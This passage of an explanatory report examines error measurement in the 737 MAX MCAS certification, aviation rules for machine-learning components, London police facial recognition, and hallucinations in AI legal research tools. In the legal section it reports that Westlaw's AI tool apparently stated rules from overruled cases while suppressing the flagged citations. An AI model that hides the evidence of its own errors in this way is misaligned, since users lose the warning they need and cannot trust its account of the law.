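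Boeing didn't consistently update its safety assessments when it changed MCAS. During certification, a description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training didn't fully know what MCAS did. This differs from the Patriot dispute, in which the Army refused to show outsiders its scores. The FAA had the legal power to examine MCAS but lacked the staff and up-to-date documents to see why it should.

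### The defence that the aircraft complied

The House Committee reports that both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed FAA regulations. Boeing has a reasonable argument for its assumptions, which were consistent with FAA guidance and which it used for all its models. In a 2019 presentation to investigators, Boeing maintained that pilots would notice the spinning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column. It said they could then fly level with the column or the trim switches and, if the movement continued, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The crew on the flight before the first accident eventually used the cutout switches, which shows that the procedure could work.

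Others made mistakes too. The replacement sensor was misaligned, and when investigators asked for proof that the mechanic had tested it, they received photographs of a different aircraft. The first officer on the fatal flight had a record of difficulty handling aircraft. These facts help explain why that flight crashed, but they are a weak defence of the certification. A severity class is supposed to hold for ordinary airlines with ordinary pilots, and a second crew on another continent lost control less than five months later.

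The claim of compliance is itself open to doubt. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found Boeing's documents on MCAS so fragmented that it was hard to tell whether the company had fully demonstrated compliance. It also recommended that the FAA check the MAX against three regulations. *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (Polek, 2019) quotes Boeing's commitment to work with the FAA on the recommendations.

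The House Committee argues that if the aircraft did comply with the rules, two crashes in less than five months prove that the rules are flawed. The crashes support this argument because they had the same cause, and the certification procedure had let the manufacturer dismiss that cause based on an untested assumption. Two accidents alone would not prove the rules flawed, since certification doesn't guarantee perfect safety.

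*Bounding the Black Box* reports that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. The 737 MAX crashes don't necessarily break that record, because the computer gave the commands its designers intended when it received a high angle-of-attack reading. The mistake was in the requirements, which allowed one sensor to trigger those commands repeatedly. Butler and Finelli describe software as correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and by that definition software can be correct even if it contributes to a crash.

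### Grounding the aircraft and letting it fly again

On 7 November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. The fix still relied on pilots to recognise the problem in time.

Regulators responded differently to the second crash. China grounded the MAX the next day, 11 March, pointing out that two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March. On the same day, the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding. It issued its own grounding order on 13 March, after refined satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site strengthened the link between the two accidents.

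All three regulators began with very little evidence, and they disagreed about the burden of proof. China and EASA treated the similarity between the two accidents as enough reason to stop flights until somebody explained it. The FAA wanted evidence of a common cause first. Waiting risked another crash, while a grounding is temporary. The FAA's caution would make more sense in a dispute over a failure rate, which two accidents can't establish.

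Regulators took much longer to agree that the aircraft was safe again. The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020. Boeing had rewritten MCAS so that it compared readings from both sensors, activated only once each time the angle of attack rose too high, and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the column. The FAA also required new simulator training and a test flight for each stored aircraft.

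Before the crashes, foreign authorities had mostly validated the FAA's certification work instead of repeating it. After them, EASA insisted on approving the design changes itself and reviewing the flight controls more broadly. It also wanted a sufficient explanation of both accidents and proof that pilots had adequate training. It cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, and let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. China approved the changes only in December 2021. The regulators were reviewing broadly the same modified aircraft, and much of the delay came from their unwillingness to accept one another's findings.

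### Components that learn from data

MCAS was conventional software, so an engineer could in principle have traced its behaviour to a written requirement and questioned that requirement. This is much harder with machine learning. Suppose a camera system has to find the runway during an approach. Nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like in all light and weather conditions, so developers collect thousands of labelled images, and a program adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its answers match the labels. The images then serve as the detailed requirement. If few of them show wet runways at dusk, the requirement has a gap that reviewers cannot find by reading a document.

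Tracing the code doesn't help either. The network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a test can execute every line of code and still reveal little about which images will cause errors. No single weight is responsible for recognising the runway markings, and a developer who adjusts the weights to fix one error may cause others.

EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators that a machine-learning system may be difficult to describe fully by breaking its requirements down level by level, as engineers do for conventional systems. It added that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review by the engineering standards body SAE International, analyses why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI.

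Testing can't show that a network meets the strictest level. A camera that takes ten images a second would take about 108 trillion in 3 billion hours. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because one misread image needn't cause a crash. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a million images from one approach provide far less evidence than a million approaches. A designer can avoid needing so many images by having conventional equipment check the network's answers, provided the two don't fail in the same conditions.

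### The rules at the end of 2026

Regulators are responding to machine learning much as they did to ordinary software, by asking for evidence about the development process. That evidence now has to cover the data as well.

| Body | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | AI Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 |
| FAA | Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance | Published 2024 |
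| EASA | Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposed 10 November 2025 |
| EASA | AI Concept Paper, Issue 3 | Proposed 3 June 2026 |
| SAE and EUROCAE | ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

EASA classifies AI systems by how much human involvement remains. Level 0 covers background processing with no link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems make automatic decisions under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2.

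The November 2025 notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA drafted them in response to the European Union's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

EASA's approach requires applicants to state where and how a system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and monitor the system's performance in service. EASA also asks whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, which Boeing had never properly tested for MCAS.

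The FAA's roadmap sets out a plan rather than requirements. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, which have no fixed version for a regulator to examine. It recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on industry standards where possible.

The most important of those standards is still unfinished. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that same month, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. Publication has since been delayed by six months. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page also lists a companion study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error,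 due in June 2027.

*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper about hardware for neural networks, explains how the standard would work. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, down from requirements to code and up through testing. The new standard uses a W, made of two Vs. In the first V, developers design and validate the model, and in the second, they implement it and verify it on the hardware that will fly. The second V relies heavily on existing standards such as DO-178C, because after training the network is ordinary code that has to run correctly. According to the paper, EASA is expected to accept compliance with the standard as evidence of compliance with EASA's own rules.

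The new difficulty is in the first V. A developer can document how the team chose and labelled every image, and an auditor can check the records, but neither can be sure that the images cover everything the aircraft will encounter. Written requirements under DO-178 could be incomplete in the same way, and people came to trust the standard largely because certified software had flown safely for decades. Learned components have no such safety record yet, which is a good reason to begin with uses where a mistake does little harm. According to Bailey, EASA's proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

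## Live facial recognition by British police

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten trials of live facial recognition on real crowds between 2016 and 2019, with officers ready to stop anyone the system picked out. Researchers from the University of Essex watched the last six. After *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) presented the results, the press reported that the system was wrong 81% of the time. The Met put its error rate at about 0.1%.

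### From a face to a stop

The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a later case and the Essex report describe much the same sequence:

1. A camera films people as they walk through a stretch of street called the zone of recognition.
2. Software finds each face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face.
3. It compares the template with those on a watchlist, which police compile mainly from custody photographs, and gives each pair a similarity score.
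4. If a score reaches the match threshold, the system sends officers an alert. Otherwise it deletes the template at once.
5. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether the match is credible.
6. If it is, officers on the street stop the person and check who they are.

Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. A longer watchlist also increases false alerts, because each passer-by can be mistaken for more people.

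### Several error rates from the same trials

The six trials produced 46 alerts, and Fussey and Murray analysed 42. Officers dismissed 16 of these as not credible. They pursued the people flagged by the other 26 but lost four, usually in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight.

The 81% figure counts 34 of the 42 alerts as wrong, but nobody had verified 20 of those 34. Fussey and Murray warn that more alerts may have been correct than the 8 verified as correct. The true error rate lies between 33% (14/42) and 81% (34/42). It is probably near the top of that range, because officers had looked at 16 of the 20 unverified alerts and judged that the system had matched the wrong person.

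The Met attacked the findings, as Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports, although it had passed up the chance to reply to a draft. Its own figure compared false alerts with all the faces the cameras had processed. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, gives 0.1% as the average for four earlier deployments, whose watchlist sizes fit the last four trials. For those four, a table by the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) lists 32 false alerts and 8 true ones. A rate of 0.1% therefore implies that the cameras processed about 32,000 faces:

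32 false alerts / 40 alerts = 80%

32 false alerts / about 32,000 faces = 0.1%

The trials yield at least two more error rates.

| What counts as an error | Denominator | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| An alert that nobody verified as correct | 42 alerts | 81% |
| A stop of the wrong person | 22 completed stops | 64% |
| An alert that officers rejected | 42 alerts | 38% |
| A false alert, last four trials only | About 32,000 faces | 0.1% |

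The 38% was calculated using the method of an earlier evaluation in South Wales, which treated the officers' judgement as ground truth. Their judgement is a poor standard here because the officers also believed the 14 alerts that led them to stop the wrong person.

Big Brother Watch's headline figure, that 84.7% of matches were false, covers every Met deployment from 2016 to May 2023. The group's text gives 150 false matches out of 175, but the percentage matches the total in its table, 150 out of 177. The 2017 Notting Hill Carnival accounts for 95 of the 150, and the Met replaced the algorithm soon afterwards. From 2022 onwards, the same table shows 3 false matches out of 19, or 16%, so the 84.7% figure, though accurate for the whole period, was misleading about the system in use when the group published it.

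Big Brother Watch also objects that the Met sometimes recorded a match as true without stopping the person. If so, the 16% may be too low.

### The passer-by and the officer

Someone who isn't on the watchlist wants to know how likely the camera is to flag them by mistake, so the number of false alerts should be divided by the number of faces scanned. An officer who has just received an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is the share of all alerts that are correct.

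The officer can't work out the answer from the passer-by's figure alone, because it also depends on how many wanted people walk past. If N people pass, w of them are on the watchlist, the system recognises a fraction t of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else, then

share of alerts that are wrong = f(N − w) / [f(N − w) + tw]

In Mansfield's test, the system had a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 and a recognition rate of 89%. At those rates, scanning a crowd of 30,000 would produce about five false alerts. If five people on the watchlist passed the cameras, the system would also produce four or five true alerts, so roughly half of all alerts would be wrong. If 50 passed, only about a tenth would be wrong, although the software and everyone else's risk of a false alert would be the same.

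British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations by June 2026, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The error rate was 100% of alerts or 0.0003% of faces scanned. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, puts the eventual total at more than 500,000 faces and the cost at £320,000, with no arrests directly from the system. Neither error rate shows whether the cameras missed wanted people or whether none came by. To find out, the police would have to send people they know past the cameras and count how many the system recognises.

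### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested live facial recognition for the Met and South Wales Police in 2022. It recruited 405 people, mostly film extras and some police cadets, and mixed them into the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Each wore a barcoded badge, which staff scanned after every walk past the cameras. The scans recorded which recruits had walked past, providing the ground truth that the 2019 trials had lacked.

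The participants were not on the police's watchlists, so nobody stopped them. The team later replayed the video against about 178,000 custody photographs, which showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It added the participants' own photographs to measure recognition. Each rate came from about 4,000 walks.

Real watchlists were much shorter, so Mansfield scaled the false alert rates down to 10,000 photographs.

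| Match threshold | Listed people recognised | False alert rate, 178,000 photographs | Estimated rate, 10,000 photographs | Participants falsely matched (Asian / Black / white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8 / 22 / 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | Under 0.004% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | Under 0.004% | 0 / 0 / 0 |

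At the default threshold of 0.60, adjusting how the software detected faces raised the recognition rate to 89% and the estimated false alert rate to 0.017%. The Met later quoted this false alert rate as "1 in 6,000".

At a setting of 0.56, two-thirds of the people the system falsely matched were Black, although Black participants made only 29% of the walks. That difference was statistically significant, but at 0.60 and above it was not, and Mansfield called the system equitable at those settings. One of his criteria for "equitable" was that any difference between groups was not statistically significant. This criterion puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a bias, and that burden is hard to meet when errors are rare.

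With the adjusted settings at 0.60, for example, the system falsely matched seven people, none of them white. White participants made 45% of the walks, so if every walk had the same chance of a false match, the probability of this result would be about 0.55^7, or 1.5%. The evidence is weaker than 1.5% suggests because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results, but it hardly shows that the groups faced the same risk. Mansfield also used still photographs to estimate the risk of a false match with a typical London watchlist. The risk was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,600 for Asian men and 1 in 4,700 for Black women, but below 1 in 10,000 for white people and Asian women.

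The system recognised 83% of Black women on the list and 90% of everyone else, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Mansfield ran many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Crowding had a clearer effect, cutting recognition from 91% to 85%, partly because taller people hid shorter ones from the camera.

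False matches also clustered in a few people. In the photograph tests, one participant resembled five people on the list, for no reason the team could find. A commuter who is prone to false matches and passes the cameras every week can therefore face a much higher risk than the average of 1 in 6,000.

The study excluded the officer's decision after an alert, the stage at which officers in the Essex trials had accepted 14 wrong matches. It also did not examine whom police put on a watchlist, where they park the van or how they treat people they stop.

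Police and critics mostly accepted the measurements but drew different conclusions from them. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* stresses that some settings produce no significant differences between groups. Big Brother Watch (2023) responded that the report confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that police could mitigate by choosing certain settings. The Minderoo Centre at Cambridge welcomed the independent testing but wanted more work on fairness, transparency and accountability. Mansfield told MPs he believed police did not use the low thresholds at which bias appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

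### The Met's figures in 2026

The Metropolitan Police now publishes a line of data for every deployment, which is far more than the US Army released about the Patriot. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a threshold of 0.64 each time, stricter than the 0.60 that Mansfield recommended. On his figures, cameras set to 0.64 miss about 21% of the people on the watchlist who pass, compared with 15% at 0.60.

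The entries from January to mid-October add up to roughly 2,880 alerts, 17 of them false, from 4.6 million faces. False alerts were 0.6% of all alerts, or about one for every 270,000 faces, so the system now does well by either measure. On the carnival weekend in August 2026, cameras around Notting Hill produced 221 alerts, one of them false, compared with 95 false alerts out of 96 in 2017.

South West Londoner reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The improvement is real, but the 2020 figure comes from a single day at Oxford Circus, when the system produced seven false alerts and one true one. The Met prefers to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which was 8,600 that day, giving an error rate of 0.08%. That rate would have met the national requirement for police systems, which Essex Police (2026) describes as fewer than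 one false alert per 1,000 faces. The same requirement would allow almost 4,600 false alerts for the Met's 4.6 million faces, more than the total number of alerts the system produced.

The Met's system appears to do better on the street than in tests, unlike the M85 bomblet, which did worse in the field. Mansfield recorded no false alerts in 4,000 walks past the cameras at a match threshold of 0.64. By the rule of three, that result could show only that the false alert rate was below about one in 13,000 for a watchlist of 18,000. The record from street deployments is much larger, but the Met scores the alerts itself, and its record contains mistakes. It lists some alerts from four deployments as neither true nor false, and one of its false alert rates is a hundred times too low.

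False alerts may still affect Black people disproportionately. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met counted 10 false alerts among more than three million faces. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, 8 of the 10 people were Black, and the Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But ten cases can be enough to show a large imbalance. If 30% of the passers-by had been Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about once in 600 times. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on the make-up of the crowd, which is hard to establish because the system deletes the data of people it doesn't match.

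Because there are so few false alerts, critics have turned to a different definition of failure. Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* that most people flagged in that period were not wanted for arrest. A correct match can still give police no reason to act. On the 2026 carnival weekend, 129 of the 221 alerts led to an arrest and about 76 led to no action. The software identified nearly all of those 76 people correctly, but they may feel that the police had no good reason to look for them.

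Other forces cannot rely on the Met's results. Essex Police commissioned Cambridge academics to test its cameras with 188 actors. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that false matches were extremely rare but the system recognised only about half of the people on the watchlist. It recognised Black participants significantly more often than others, so a wanted white person was more likely to pass undetected. An NPL study of the force's system found no statistically significant bias at the three thresholds it examined.

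### Searches of stored photographs

Police also run retrospective searches, in which software compares a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with stored custody photographs and returns a ranked list of candidates. In Mansfield's test, the Met's software put the right person first every time. The Police National Database uses different software, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested on the images from Mansfield's study. The laboratory found bias. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* asks the police inspectorate to investigate, and expresses confidence that training and working practices protect the public from the bias.

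Police and crime commissioners were less reassured, saying the absence of known harm in individual cases was "more by luck than design", according to the technology news site DIGIT. The data protection regulator was disappointed that nobody had told it about the problem earlier.

### The High Court and the government

In February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents. The software made the false match, but he was held that long because of how the officers handled it, which no laboratory test has measured.

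Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. In an earlier case about South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal had criticised the lack of clear rules on who could be on a watchlist and where cameras could go. On 21 April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Met's policy from September 2024 had fixed those defects, and dismissed the claim.

The judges said they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. They refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness because the case was only about whether the policy gave officers too much discretion. The ruling therefore doesn't support either side's error rate. The claimants also hadn't argued that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) considers the questions left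 open by the case's narrow scope. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that the claimants would appeal.

The government opened a consultation on police use of facial recognition in December 2025, according to the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025). The Metropolitan Police did not wait for new legislation before planning to expand its use of the technology. In June, Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported on plans for the West End and Soho, which critics called rushed. By November, the government's position was that police should use live cameras only to look for wanted criminals, according to *Facial Recognition Security* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells the technology. Such a rule would limit who goes on the watchlist, but the cameras would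 still have to scan everyone who walks past.

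## Errors in AI legal research tools

Checking an AI tool's answer about the law takes time because someone has to read the cases it cites, and many lawyers have skipped this step. In 2023, a federal court in New York sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI "hallucinations" (false statements that a language model presents as fact), including 1,264 from 2026.

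LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, dominate the market for legal databases. In late 2023 both released AI research tools that they said avoided hallucinations. Researchers at Stanford and Yale then found them in 17% to 33% of the tools' answers, and Thomson Reuters replied that its main product was about 90% accurate.

### Answering from retrieved documents

The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They search a database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then pass text from those documents to a language model, which uses it to write an answer with citations. If a lawyer asks when a court decided an obscure case, a model relying only on its training may produce a plausible but wrong year. With RAG, it can take the date from the case record.

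Vendors expected invented citations to disappear. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) quotes LexisNexis's promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, advertised that its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

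A model can misread a real case. A court's opinion usually describes the losing side's arguments and lower courts' decisions as well as the court's own ruling, and its text stays the same after a later court overrules it. Westlaw's tool, for example, attributed to the Supreme Court the opposite of what it decided in *Robers v. United States*.

### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues registered 202 questions in March 2024, before testing the products on them:

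- 80 general research questions, some from bar exam practice books;
- 70 about law that varies between places or had changed over time;
- 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion;
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from solar panels.

The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and cited supporting sources for its key statements. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave correct information without citing sources. It was a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Another grader marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first marks and agreed with them on 85.4% of the answers.

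| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column can be calculated from the others, and the article's figures vary by about a percentage point. Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, ties for the lowest hallucination rate over all questions but has the highest rate when incomplete answers are excluded. GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated more often over all questions than any of the three legal research tools.

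With 202 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points for Lexis+ AI and 6 or 7 for Westlaw, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between their hallucination rates. Answer length explains some of the gap, because Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, which gave Westlaw more opportunities to make a mistake. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated in about 26% of its answers at Westlaw's length, still below Westlaw's 33%.

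The products also tended to fail for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those in Westlaw. In Westlaw, 61% involved reasoning errors, which a better search engine would do little to fix.

These rates are for products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI that April, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study also predates LexisNexis's Protégé and the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters launched in August 2025.

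### What counts as a hallucination

Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, responded that the researchers had taken "a wider position" on what a hallucination is, and that the company's own analysis indicated a much lower rate. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports him saying that the company's promise covered only linked citations, which users can click to open the source. Dahn had also been talking mainly about made-up cases and statutes, though another Thomson Reuters executive defined hallucinations as answers that "sound plausible but are completely false".

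Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge decided. They also give a hypothetical answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

| A hallucination is | Wilgarten answer | *Miranda* answer |
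|---|---|---|
| A linked citation to a source that does not exist (LexisNexis) | No | No |
| A made-up case, statute or regulation (Dahn) | No | No |
| A plausible but completely false answer (Thomson Reuters press release) | Arguable | No |
| A false statement or an unsupportive source (Magesh and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |

The narrow definitions have some merit. Software can check whether a link leads to a real case, and invented cases were what first got lawyers into trouble. But as Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would also be "hallucination-free" under these definitions. LexisNexis could have advertised only that its links led to real cases. Even that claim is open to doubt, because a 2024 report described Lexis+ AI citing cases from 2025.

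A company can also improve its score under a narrow definition of error without making the answers better. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool was suppressing citations that Westlaw's warning system had flagged as bad law. If so, users lost the citation that would have alerted them to the problem.

A brief drafted with AI can cite real authorities and still misrepresent them, as happened in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A court-appointed lawyer had drafted two briefs with CoCounsel, and the judges became suspicious when they noticed that one file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The briefs attributed invented quotations to real authorities and wrongly stated that the court had reversed a sentencing decision it had upheld. The judges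 removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment for the appeal. None of these errors would count as a hallucination under either of the first two definitions in the table. The lawyer admitted that he hadn't checked the draft properly, and one case is not enough to show how often CoCounsel makes such errors.

The broad definition is also crude, since it counts one false sentence in a 350-word answer as much as an answer that is wrong throughout. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) applied a loose and a strict definition to eight systems built for research. One system, which used GPT-5, answered questions about the European Union's data protection law. Under the loose definition, 36.2% of its answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, the second-worst result of the eight. Under the strict definition, which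 counts only contradicted claims, its rate was 5.3%, the best result. Part of that difference may come from the scoring procedure. Several other systems have a higher rate under the strict definition than under the loose one, which would be impossible if both rates came from the same labels.

### Accuracy of 42% or 90%

Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) dates the company's figure of 90% to June 2024. In a post for Thomson Reuters, Dahn said the company had tested AI-Assisted Research on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. He suggested the Stanford figures were worse partly because the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

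The mix of question types cannot account for the whole difference. An accuracy of 42% means about 85 accurate answers out of 202. Suppose customers never ask about simple facts or start from a false premise, and Westlaw's tool got all 52 of those questions wrong. All 85 accurate answers would then have come from the other 150 questions, an accuracy of 57%. For accuracy to reach 90%, the general questions would also have to be much harder than those customers ask, or the company's graders more lenient. Dahn's post includes neither the questions nor the grading rules, so outsiders can't check either explanation.

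Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately made the test difficult and that it doesn't estimate the error rate in everyday use. Their results can refute a claim that hallucinations have been eliminated, because that takes only a few clear counterexamples. The results can't refute a claim of 90% accuracy on customers' questions, because only the vendors know what customers ask.

### The wrong product

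The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access, so they instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's guides and checklists rather than cases and statutes. That tool answered only 18% of the questions accurately.

Thomson Reuters objected that the product wasn't meant for this use. In its *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who manages Practical Law, writes that the product's designers meant it to decline questions outside its own material. It is hard to fault the product for refusing such questions, but that doesn't excuse the ones it answered wrongly. For example, when asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case, it accepted the false premise. A law firm's knowledge manager put the same question to AI-Assisted Research, which correctly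 replied that she hadn't dissented.

Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, said the refusals illustrated the lack of transparency the study was about. Colbert writes that Thomson Reuters provided access to the right product after seeing the paper in the days before publication, while the researchers say they got it only after publication. LexisNexis had reservations about the definition but advertised the comparison in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which puts the accuracy of Lexis+ AI at more than three times that of Ask Practical Law AI.

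Thomson Reuters was right that the first comparison was unfair. Stanford researchers tested its Westlaw tool, AI-Assisted Research, in late May. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the tool was more accurate than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated much more often. Its hallucination rate was 33%, nearly twice that of LexisNexis.

### Benchmarks that vendors can leave

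Both sides said they wanted a shared benchmark, and Thomson Reuters proposed a consortium to build one. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published its first legal report in February 2025, covering tasks such as summarising documents. Participants included Thomson Reuters and the legal AI company Harvey. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), LexisNexis withdrew because a product upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate".

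Vals AI left legal research for a separate report, *VLAIR* (2025), which it published that October. The report covers only Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in. A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark did not suit enterprise tools.

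Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. Vendors might not join without this right, but it also lets a company publish only good results. Thomson Reuters promotes the February report on its website in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*.

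Six law firms helped write 200 questions with reference answers for the October report. Another firm supplied lawyers who answered the same questions within two weeks, using any research tools except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81% and the lawyers 71%.

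These scores can't be compared with the Stanford ones, partly because the two tests treat length in opposite ways. In the Stanford study, a longer answer was more likely to contain an error that spoiled it. In Vals AI's test, an answer lost marks if it left out part of the reference answer, and Vals AI thinks this lowered the lawyers' scores because they wrote more concisely. The Vals AI result is good evidence that AI tools match lawyers on self-contained questions, but weaker evidence that they are better at research, because the test allowed no follow-up questions.

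Harvey released its own benchmark in May 2026. Baruo (2026), in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*, reports that leading models completed fewer than 10% of its tasks. A task counted as complete only if the model met every criterion, and there were about 75,000 criteria for some 1,200 tasks, or roughly 60 per task. A model that met each criterion 96% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 9% of such tasks.

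### Who decides the right legal answer

All these tests need an answer key, but some legal questions don't have a settled answer. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose an "unsettled" label for questions on which legal authorities reasonably conflict. Even when the facts make the right answer clear, a grader who checks only that the citation exists and is on topic can pass a wrong one. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer of "yes" could cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit, but another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

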